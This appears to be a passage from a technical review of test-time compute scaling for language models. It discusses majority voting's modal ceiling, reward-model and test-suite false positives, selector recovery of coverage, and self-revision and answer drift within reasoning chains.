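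By the law of large numbers, as attempts accumulate, the share of votes for each answer approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the winner settles on the model's most common answer. Voted accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common value. It does not depend on the number of attempts.

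They measured the ceiling on two sets of published outputs. On grade-school problems from GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each problem. Coverage reached 1.00, while voted accuracy levelled off at 0.87. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 256 attempts at each. Coverage reached 0.88, while voted accuracy rose from 0.27 with a single attempt to 0.45 by about 64 attempts, then levelled off.

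The vote was correct on 45% of the problems, but the model got more than half its attempts right on only 20%. On the other 25%, at least half the attempts were wrong, and the vote still succeeded because the wrong answers differed from one another. Voted accuracy levels off early because the 256 answers to a typical problem were spread about as widely as 13 equally common answers would be, and a few dozen samples are usually enough to find the most common answer in a spread that size.

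### When voting makes things worse

On the problem where a wrong answer is the most common, the vote's chance of being right falls from 20% to almost zero as more samples are drawn, while coverage approaches 100%. Bay and Yearick prove that this happens on any problem where the correct answer is possible but isn't the most common one. The theorem applies to single problems. Bay and Yearick's benchmark curves flattened but did not fall, because voting improves accuracy on some problems and reduces it on others.

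*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares a vote over 64 answers with a single answer for two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

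The two findings are consistent because voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. When a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, voting can lower accuracy by at most the probability that a single answer was correct, which is under 50%. The worst losses in the data were 47 and 46 points. Voting can raise accuracy by up to 75 points on a four-option question where the correct answer is the most common, and the largest gains were 66 and 70 points. Multiple choice also makes voting less effective because the errors are spread over only three wrong answers.

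Strong agreement among a model's answers makes the leading answer more likely to be correct, but the model may also be repeating a common mistake. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of eight initial samples agreed on it, and voted over 64 samples otherwise. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8% with this rule and 36.9% when it always voted over 64, so the rule saved samples but did not improve accuracy. On the questions where Llama's answers agreed most, its most common answer was correct only 28.6% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other models, including versions of GPT-4.1. In the fifth of runs with the strongest agreement, the consensus was correct between 42% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and task.

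### Why learned reward models level off too

A reward model could in principle pick out the correct solution even if only one of 10,000 were correct, so its plateau in Brown and colleagues' results is harder to explain than the plateau of voting.

As the number of outputs grows, best-of-N selects from a smaller and smaller top fraction of the scores. Iyengar proves that its accuracy on a problem converges to the share of correct outputs within that fraction. If the scorer also gives its highest scores to some wrong outputs, more attempts produce more top-scoring wrong outputs along with the correct ones.

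Suppose a scorer gives its top mark to half of all correct outputs and to only 5% of wrong ones. That sounds like a good scorer. With enough attempts some output will always have the top mark, and the chance that it is correct is

$$\frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

The chance that an output with the top mark is correct is 71% for a problem with $p = 0.2$, 17% with $p = 0.02$, and 2% with $p = 0.002$. The scorer separates correct from wrong outputs equally well in all three cases. But at $p = 0.002$ there are 499 wrong outputs for every correct one, so the few per cent of wrong outputs that get the top mark far outnumber the correct ones that do. For half of the top-marked outputs to be correct at $p = 0.002$, a correct output would have to be 499 times as likely as a wrong one to get the top mark.

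This is why accuracy levels off while coverage is still climbing. The problems that become covered between 100 and 10,000 attempts have success rates of about 1% or lower, and selecting their correct answers takes an almost perfect scorer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in verifiers, describes the theoretical limit in similar terms. It depends on how a verifier performs when it must accept almost no wrong answers, which tests at small budgets can't predict.

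A scorer can raise the plateau a lot, but only on tasks where it picks correct answers more reliably. Iyengar tested Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many judges and reward models, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With 4 to 64 attempts, the answer with the highest combined score was correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500. On GPQA, Weaver reached only about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from asking a single judge to accept or reject each answer.

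*AgentV-RL* (2026) compares scorers on MATH-500 at 32, 64 and 128 attempts. Accuracy was 53.0%, 50.4% and 51.0% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge that only reads the text. It rose from 73.8% to 76.2% to 79.0% with a trained verifier that can also use tools, built on Qwen3-4B. A version of the trained verifier built on Llama3-8B stayed at around 60%, so training and tools did not always remove the plateau.

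Scorers can do more damage when they judge unfinished solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a search that writes solutions step by step, scores the partial solutions and continues only the best. If the scorer discards every promising start, the search never produces a correct answer, so coverage suffers too. On the hardest MATH problems, coverage was 7.0 points higher for a search with one output than for a single independent attempt, but 23.9 points lower for a search with 32 outputs than for 32 independent attempts. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the 7-billion-parameter models had written a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but the scorer discarded it.

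A scorer's error rate can also change when a stronger model writes the answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% from a stronger one. The problem may be less serious for reward models. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models at a fixed threshold, but the difference disappeared once he adjusted the threshold for each model. Best-of-N uses no threshold and compares only answers to the same question, so a general upward shift in scores wouldn't change which answer it picks.

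### Stronger models

Reasoning models solve many more problems outright, which leaves less for a vote to fix. They also tend to repeat their mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares two sizes of Qwen3 with and without a long chain of thought, using the same weights in both modes. The study drew eight answers per problem on five benchmarks and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. (For the invented problems above, it is about 20% with the popular mistake and 1% with scattered ones.) Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

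This should make voting less useful, but turning reasoning on also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. Voting on those problems depends most on the wrong answers differing from one another. The two effects roughly cancelled. Across the eight models in the study, going from one answer to a vote over eight answers raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, which cut the error rate by a quarter in both cases.

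Althoubi also tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to answers the model seemed confident about. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark tested was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured the gap between coverage and voted accuracy on 150 recent competition problems with three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time on average, and coverage was 87.7%. This gap of about 9 points is far smaller than the 57 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, but the MATH figure comes from 10,000 attempts, and the gap grows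 with more attempts.

Drawing more answers from the same model seldom changed the result. Ma and Zhang drew eight more and replaced the voted answer only if enough of the new ones agreed on a different answer. When they required at least seven of the eight to agree, the new answers never overturned a vote. Using a second, stronger model fixed some of the weakest model's errors, but a vote over the stronger model's eight answers alone was more accurate than the combination.

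When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 answers in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). A perfect selector would have fixed those cases, but in the other 57% there was no correct answer to select.

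## How much of the coverage can tests, proof checkers and model judges recover?

A sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a wrong output, can recover all of the coverage. The system draws attempts until one passes and returns that one, so final accuracy equals coverage as long as the checker also accepts the correct outputs. Tests and model judges accept some wrong outputs, so the share of coverage they recover depends on how hard the problems are and how many attempts the system makes.

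### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its proofs are detailed enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step against the rules of logic, and Lean rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid. If a model writes 1,000 proofs of a theorem and only one is valid, Lean identifies it. The coverage that Brown and colleagues measured on formal proofs is therefore also the accuracy a user would get.

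Lean can also reject a correct proof, for example when the check runs past a time limit. These rejections increase the number of attempts needed to reach a given accuracy. If each attempt is correct with probability $p$ and the checker accepts a correct one with probability $\tau$, the chance of returning a correct proof within $N$ attempts is $1-(1-\tau p)^N$. A checker that times out on half of the correct proofs therefore has the same effect as halving the model's success rate, and the model needs about twice as many attempts to compensate.

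Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so it accepts a valid proof even if the problem was translated incorrectly.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

A test suite runs a program on a finite list of inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs will pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives examples from a set of short Python tasks. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other passing programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

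A wrong output that passes is a false positive. Let $f$ be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong output. If a system makes up to $N$ attempts and returns one that passes, the chance that it returns a correct answer is

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}\left[1-\bigl(1-\tau p - f(1-p)\bigr)^N\right].$$

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one output passes, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction is the share of passing outputs that are correct, and it caps accuracy. Best-of-N with a reward model has the same kind of cap.

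Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. The table applies the formula to the benchmark from the previous section, which has four equal groups of problems that the model solves 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 1% |
| 10 | 36% | 36% | 7% |
| 100 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
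| 1,000 | 85% | 55% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 55% | 45% |

With up to ten attempts, these tests recover almost as much as perfect ones would. Iyengar proves more generally that false positives can lower accuracy by at most $N$ times the average false positive rate, which is little when $N$ is small. By 1,000 attempts, accuracy has stopped rising, at 55%. In the hardest group, 20 wrong programs pass the tests for every correct one.

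A 1% false positive rate is also optimistic. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. Suppose a verifier rejects 75% of wrong programs and accepts every correct one. If 5% of the programs generated for a problem are correct, only 17% of those that pass will be correct.

Stroebl and colleagues made the argument about the ceiling in 2024 and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with few tests each. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ have similar tasks with many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran the extended tests on them. The lower a model's single-attempt accuracy, the more of its passing programs were wrong. Some weaker models' passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o,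 so those models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts. A subset of tasks with especially poor tests caused most of the effect.

According to the formula, extra attempts never reduce the chance of returning a correct program, but they increase the chance of returning a wrong one. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, nothing when no program passed, and a penalty of 0 to 8 points for a wrong program. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. In the table above, a penalty of 1 gives net scores of 13, 29, 20 and 11 points per hundred problems at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, so ten is the best of these limits. Easy problems are finished within a few attempts, and later attempts go to problems where a passing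 program is more likely to be wrong. For some models, such as the Code Llama family, false positives rose much more slowly, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

Later work supports both the ceiling and the use of verifiers. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading of final answers with grading by hand, which also catches faulty reasoning. Both scores generally rose with more attempts, but the gap between them persisted at every budget, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks. Setlur and colleagues (2025) showed in theory that scaling with a verifier has a growing advantage over scaling without one. These findings are compatible because an imperfect verifier's ceiling can still be far above that of voting.

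### What selectors recover from five programs

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, measured how much of the coverage several selectors recover from the same outputs. In the main test, the open model Qwen3.6-35B wrote five programs for each of the 1,055 programming problems in LiveCodeBench, and each selector chose one of the five. Hu's framework, OracleGap, uses the first program as the baseline, because a user who asked only once would have received it.

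A problem is recoverable if the first program is wrong and another of the five is correct. A selector gains by choosing a correct program on a recoverable problem, and it does harm by replacing a correct first program with a wrong one. In Hu's notation,

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{recoverable and signal defined})\,q - P(\text{first correct and signal defined})\,h,$$

where $q$ is the share of those recoverable problems that the selector wins and $h$ is the share of those correct first programs that it spoils. The signal is defined when the selector has something to go on, such as tests that run or a judge's reply that the software can read. Without one, the system keeps the first program.

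Hu ran the experiment three times, for a total of 2,888 results per selector.

| Selector | Final accuracy | Recoverable problems won | Correct answers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 72.33% | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller model from another family as judge | 74.31% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests written by a model | 75.03% | 80 | 2 |
| Model from the same family as judge | 75.83% | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests | 80.47% | 235 | 0 |
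| Perfect selector (coverage) | 84.07% | 339 | 0 |

Public tests, the examples that come with a problem, recovered 69% of the recoverable problems without replacing any correct program with a wrong one. The better model judge recovered 59% but lost about half of that gain by replacing correct programs with wrong ones. These losses matter because 2,089 first programs were correct and only 339 problems were recoverable, so losing 1% of the correct programs cancels the gain from recovering 6% of the recoverable problems.

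Before running the experiment, Hu predicted that generated tests would beat the model judges, but they beat only the smaller one. The better judge scored 0.80 points higher than the tests, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.38 to 2.01). The tests might still be preferable when it is especially important not to replace working code with broken code, because they did this to 2 correct programs, compared with 98 for the judge.

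The generated tests did so little harm partly because they seldom changed which program the system chose. The model produced tests for 77% of the cases, but at least one of the five programs passed them in only 36%. In the rest, the system kept the first program, whether or not it was correct.

To find out why the two kinds of test differ so much, Hu compared their verdicts on 14,440 programs with the official results. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient,

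$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the correct programs that passed and the wrong ones that failed, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the wrong programs that passed and the correct ones that failed. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Public tests scored 0.825 and generated tests 0.248.

The overall share of correct verdicts was 92.98% for the public tests and 53.05% for the generated ones. This measure can mislead, since a test suite that passed every program would have been right about 72% of the time without separating correct programs from wrong ones. Together, the two figures for the generated tests imply that roughly 40% of the correct programs and 15% of the wrong ones passed, so most of the tests' errors were rejections of correct programs. One cause is that a model can get the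 expected output of its own test wrong, which makes a correct program fail.

Results from public tests are closer to an upper bound than to what every programmer can expect, because a request like "make the settings page load faster" usually comes without the examples that contest problems include.

### Mathematics and multiple choice

Hu's mathematics test used 250 problems from the hardest level of MATH, again with three runs. The best selector was a form of majority vote. An ordinary majority vote compares answers as text, so it may count 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Hu's selector uses software that recognises equal expressions to group the answers, then picks from the largest group. It beat the ordinary vote by 4.67 points, replacing 39 wrong answers with right ones and 4 right answers with wrong ones. The selector doesn't check any answer against the question, so it still fails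 when the most common answer is wrong.

The same-family model judge scored 3.20 percentage points below the ordinary vote, and the other model judge scored 1.87 points below it. A separate selector that did try to check answers against the question got 419 of 750 right, one fewer than the vote.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the first answer was correct 47.64% of the time and coverage was 50.67%, so even a perfect selector could gain only 3.03 points. In 87.54% of the pools, all five outputs gave the same answer. The majority vote and the same-family judge both scored 45.96%, lower than the first answer alone.

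On GPQA, the judge lowered accuracy by spoiling only a small share of the correct first answers. Over three runs, 283 first answers were correct and 18 questions were recoverable. The judge recovered 5 of the 18 but replaced 15 of the 283 correct answers with wrong ones. Recovering all 18 would have left it only 3 ahead. The other judge spoiled 20 correct answers, so it would have lost accuracy even if it had recovered all 18.

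These figures come from one model with one sampling setup. The recoverable share fell to 0.67% with a smaller Qwen model, and Hu notes that more varied sampling could raise it. Hu therefore recommends measuring coverage on a small labelled set before adopting any selector.

### Work with no checker

Some tasks have no tests and no agreed answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. The 92 test pairs come from proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and experienced safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. In each pair, the proposal that a researcher preferred counts as correct.

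Researchers' preferences initially matched those of others who had judged the same proposals only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement reached 68% on judgments they felt strongly confident about. The benchmark also keeps only pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, and Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on those at 77%.

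Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, though with 92 pairs each score has a margin of about 10 points either way. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, and it was the only model that improved with more effort in both of the test's formats. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

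A judge this weak recovers little of the coverage. Suppose a system writes eight proposals and the judge picks a winner through a three-round knockout. If the judge chooses the better proposal in 60% of comparisons, the best of the eight wins 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. At 77%, the best proposal wins 46% of the time. Both figures are probably higher than in real use, because TASTE leaves out comparisons between proposals of similar quality.

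Some of the errors look systematic. Each proposal answers a question, and models that see the question put too much weight on how well the proposal answers it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

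A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 used very few tokens and could not search the web. The increase from 48% to 60% with more effort gives some support to the objection about Fable 5.

A judge can also be too lenient to be useful. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot unsound research proposals. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. With that prompt, a sound proposal was still only 1.7 times as likely to pass as an unsound one, so if a fifth of all proposals were sound, about 30% of those that passed would be sound.

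Research is much easier to automate when an experiment can check the answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy, and scored each attempt on public benchmarks. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Benchmarks can have false positives, just as test suites can, so the experimenters also tested the winning methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. When experimental results can guide them, models may well have better research judgment than TASTE suggests.

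### What checking costs

Running public tests or checking a Lean proof takes computing time but no tokens. Generating tests uses tokens once per problem, because the same tests are run on every candidate program. A model judge uses the most tokens, and the number depends on how the system uses the judge.

At 50 dollars per million output tokens, five outputs of 20,000 tokens each from GPT-6 Astra cost 5 dollars. A judge that reads all five final solutions together, at 1,500 tokens each, and reasons for 20,000 tokens adds about 1.08 dollars, roughly the cost of one more attempt. If it spends that much reasoning on each solution separately, it adds about 5.08 dollars, which roughly doubles the total cost.

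Using part of a large budget for checking can still be worthwhile. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 attempts to 50 would lower coverage only from 83% to about 79% by the power law, and voted accuracy would barely change. A good checker using the other half of the budget could then improve on voted accuracy by up to nearly 40 points. With a budget of two attempts, giving one up for a judge makes no sense, because only one output is left to choose from.

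Asking the same judge again also adds less than one might expect from the extra compute. As Iyengar notes, repeated verdicts on one output are not independent, so a judge that missed a flaw the first time is likely to miss it again. A new attempt at the problem at least has another chance of being correct.

Failed attempts tend to use more tokens than successful ones. In every set of problems that *Give Up to Get More* (2026) examined, correct outputs were shorter than incorrect ones, and the problems the model solved least often had the longest outputs. A fixed token budget therefore allows fewer attempts on hard problems than on easy ones, and giving up early on hopeless problems saves more tokens than the number of skipped attempts suggests.

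Hu did not compare the selectors at equal token counts, so the LiveCodeBench table doesn't show whether using the judge's tokens to generate more programs would have gained as much as the judge's 3.50 points. In Hu's earlier, rougher measurements, generated tests and the same-family judge gained about the same per token, and the smaller judge gained less.

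## What happens when a model keeps revising its own answer?

A system that keeps revising one answer still has a selector, because it always returns the last answer, and this can discard a correct answer from an earlier round. Revision helps only if the model corrects wrong answers more often than it replaces correct ones with wrong ones.

### Repairs and losses

Let $p$ be the share of problems that the model gets right at first, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it loses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy as

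$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d.$$

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability $p = 0.6$, and revision repairs a wrong answer and spoils a right one at the same rate, $r = d = 0.1$. Of 100 problems, 60 start right and 40 start wrong. Revision repairs 4 of the 40 and spoils 6 of the 60, so accuracy falls by 2 points, to 58%. It falls because there are more right answers to spoil than wrong answers to repair.

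Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the break-even point, $p = r/(r+d)$, which is 0.5 here. Revision raises accuracy for a model that starts below that point and lowers it for one that starts above. A strong model therefore benefits only if it rarely changes right answers to wrong ones. At 90% accuracy with a repair rate of 10%, for example, it must lose fewer than one in 90 of its right answers.

If $r$ and $d$ stay the same in every round, the break-even point is also where accuracy ends up. Writing $p_t$ for accuracy after $t$ revisions,

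$$p_{t+1} - \frac{r}{r+d} = (1-r-d)\left(p_t - \frac{r}{r+d}\right).$$

With $r = d = 0.1$, each revision moves accuracy a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%. Meanwhile, coverage keeps rising. A problem stays uncovered only if it starts wrong and every revision fails to repair it, so coverage after $t$ revisions is $1-(1-p)(1-r)^t$.

| Revisions | Coverage | Accuracy of the last answer |
|---|---|---|
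| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 58% |
| 5 | 76% | 53% |
| 10 | 86% | 51% |
| 40 | 99% | 50% |

In an example where the repair rate stays constant, the model has solved nearly every problem at some point after 40 revisions, but half of the answers it returns are wrong. Real repair rates don't stay constant, so real coverage rises much less.

### Forty forced revisions

In February 2025 Zeng and colleagues published what seems to be the first direct comparison of revision and parallel sampling on open reasoning models. They used 90 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, to test QwQ, LIMO and three distilled versions of R1 (smaller models trained to imitate it) with 32, 14 and 1.5 billion parameters. The full R1 was too expensive to include in the revision tests.

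The accuracy of QwQ and the smallest distilled model fell steadily over the 40 forced revisions. The other three models improved at first and then fluctuated, with no further gain in corrections after about ten steps. Every model corrected fewer than 10% of its wrong answers, and QwQ and the smallest model turned correct answers into wrong ones at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones.

With a repair rate that low, revision can improve accuracy only slightly. The 32-billion-parameter model answered about 60% of the AIME questions correctly in one attempt. If it corrected 10% of its wrong answers and never changed a right answer to a wrong one, it would gain about 4 points. A majority vote over 16 independent attempts raised the same model's accuracy to 72.9%.

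Most of the failed revisions by the larger distilled models changed nothing.

| Model | Wrong answers kept unchanged |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32b | 72% |
| R1-Distill-14b | 70% |
| R1-Distill-1.5b | 58% |
| LIMO | 54% |
| QwQ | 32% |

QwQ changed its wrong answers far more readily but did no better, since willingness to reconsider helps only if the model can also tell which answer is better. It corrected fewer than 10% of its wrong answers and kept 32%, so more than half must have become other wrong answers.

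Zeng and colleagues then compared 40 revisions with 10 parallel attempts for QwQ and the 32-billion-parameter model, plotting results against the number of tokens generated. At equal tokens, coverage grew much more with parallel attempts, perhaps because each revision starts from a text that already contains the reasoning for the old answer. The two methods were closer in accuracy at small budgets. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two attempts, whereas revision improved the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy until it had generated about 10,000 tokens, but not beyond that. Comparing the methods at equal tokens also favors revision, since generating a token takes more computation when the text before it is longer.

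The experiment tests only revision that is forced by appending "Wait" when the model would otherwise have stopped. Forced revision may give worse results than revision the model starts unprompted.

A second test in the same study avoids this problem. Zeng and colleagues drew five solutions to each question and sorted them by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest and no more accurate, and on questions with both right and wrong solutions, the right ones were shorter on average. I would not read this as proof that length does harm, because an attempt that goes wrong early needs more correction and so runs longer. Length still carries some information, and they used it in a vote that scores each answer by $c/\log l$, where $c$ is the number of solutions giving that answer and $l$ is their average length. With 16 attempts on AIME, this vote scored between half a point lower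 and 2.2 points higher than an ordinary vote across the five models.

### Revision in newer models

All of those models are now nearly two years old. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported a gentler test on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B, the only two of their five low-cost models with enough context for a full critique. They ran one round of self-refine, and if the critique approved the first answer, the system returned it unchanged.

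| Task | Flash, one answer | Flash, revised | Qwen3-Next, one answer | Qwen3-Next, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 46 | 48 | 31 | 30 |
| Programming (100) | 99 | 98 | 76 | 76 |

In mathematics, revision fixed 2 of Flash's 14 failures and lost none of its 46 right answers, though one of the two fixes only filled in an empty output. Qwen3-Next fixed none of its 29 failures and lost one of its 31 right answers. Flash's one loss in programming came from a software fault. The critique hit its length limit, and the system submitted an empty program instead of keeping the first one. These models no longer change many right answers to wrong ones, but they rarely fix wrong answers either. Flash did better with three independent attempts and a judge, which solved 52 of the 60 mathematics problems but cost 17.6 cents per problem, compared with 9.6 cents for revision.

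On AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes errands in simulated apps, Flash's score fell from 78 to 55 of 160 tasks when it reviewed its own progress after every two steps. It lost 34 tasks that it had solved without the reviews and gained 11. Some of this difference is chance, since each score comes from a separate run, but chance alone would produce a more even split between losses and gains. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo than a bad revision to an essay, which leaves the old draft intact, because the agent may have already sent a message or deleted a file.

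Outside information can raise $r$ and lower $d$ at the same time. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ziru Chen and colleagues in which revision beat best-of-N once the feedback was more than 90% accurate. Error messages from running a program can come close to that accuracy, but a model's assessment of its own proof usually can't.

### Answers that appear and disappear within one chain of thought

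Studying only final answers misses the revisions inside a single long chain of thought, so researchers examine the intermediate answers in three ways. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) searches the text for boxed results and phrases such as "the answer is", which finds only the answers that the model presents as answers. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) cuts the chain after every step and appends a sentence announcing that the model has suddenly found the answer, which forces it to give one. This yields an answer at every step, even where the model was only guessing. For puzzles, a simulator can check each proposed solution, as in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

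Lee and colleagues define answer drift as follows. Let $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_K$ be the answers that a chain passes through, in order, and $a^*$ the correct one. The chain drifts if

$$\hat a_K \neq a^* \quad\text{and}\quad \hat a_i = a^* \ \text{for some } i < K.$$

Drift is therefore the coverage gap of a single chain. If a system could stop each chain at its first correct answer, its accuracy would equal the chain's coverage. The drift rate is that coverage minus the system's actual accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues measured both for two text-only reasoning models.

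| Model and benchmark | Final accuracy | Correct at some point | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

These rates are probably too high because lucky guesses inflate them, as they inflate coverage, especially on GPQA, which has four options per question and more than a hundred forced answers per chain. But guessing can't fully explain them. AIME answers are hard to guess, and in Caldarella and colleagues' larger set of tests on questions about images, drift was about twice as common on questions without answer options as on multiple-choice ones. The AIME rates are also uncertain because the 2025 competition had only 30 questions.

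The models are also from 2025, though the study is from 2026. The newest closed models are harder to examine because this method has to cut up a model's reasoning, which OpenAI, for one, doesn't show developers.

Caldarella and colleagues had another model sort 4,842 drifting chains from the image tests by their main error, which was rarely arithmetic. More often, the model being tested misread the picture on a second look or drew a conclusion that contradicted its own reasoning. In one question about a food web, it correctly answered that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It then switched its answer to herring, even though it had just explained that herring would increase.

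When a model looks at an image again, its later reading is not necessarily better than its earlier one. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) examines models that return to an image several times while reasoning. From one look to the next, the model's report changed from correct to wrong 4.2% of the time and from wrong to correct 4.0% of the time. Yet when two looks conflicted, the final answer in all four models agreed more often with the later one. Returning the last answer is thus partly a habit of the models, as well as a rule that engineers impose.

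Some chains reach the correct answer but never return it. Lee and colleagues describe an AIME problem on which a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model correctly computed 2304 − 2025 = 279, kept trying to verify it, and ran out of tokens without giving a final answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found similar behaviour on a counting task. Of 697 failed chains, 140 repeated nearly identical checks until the budget ran out, in some cases after reaching the right count and abandoning it. In another 55, the model had an answer but left it out of the reply.

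### How much reasoning comes after the answer

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a reasoning chain comes after the model first reaches its final answer. They forced five open reasoning models to give a trial answer at each step on five benchmarks, then found the earliest step where the trial answer matched the model's final one. Depending on the model, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step.

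The half of the reasoning that comes after the model first reaches its final answer is not all waste. The figure is based on the model's own final answer, right or wrong, so it includes chains that settled early on a mistake. It also counts any reasoning in which a chain switches to another answer and then returns to the first. Even a check that confirms the answer has some value, because the result wasn't known beforehand.

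The best chain length also varies with the problem. Shojaee and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. With one to four discs, the model tended to find the right solution early and then explore wrong ones. With five to seven discs, its proposed solutions got slightly better as the chain went on. With eight or more, almost none were right at any point. A limit short enough to prevent overthinking on the small puzzles would have cut off some solutions to the medium ones.

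### Stopping sooner

The obvious remedy is to stop once the answer looks settled. Two simple signals of this are confidence, the probability the model gives to the tokens of a trial answer, and consistency, when several trial answers in a row agree. Min and colleagues found that if the model had stopped the first time its confidence passed 0.95, its answer would have been wrong 44% of the time. If it had stopped the first time three trial answers in a row matched, its answer would have been wrong 64% of the time.

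Of the chains with a wrong answer at a confidence stop, 42% went on to finish correctly, as did 55% of those with a wrong answer at a consistency stop. Multiplying the averages suggests that stopping would have discarded a correct final answer at roughly a fifth of confidence stops and a third of consistency stops.

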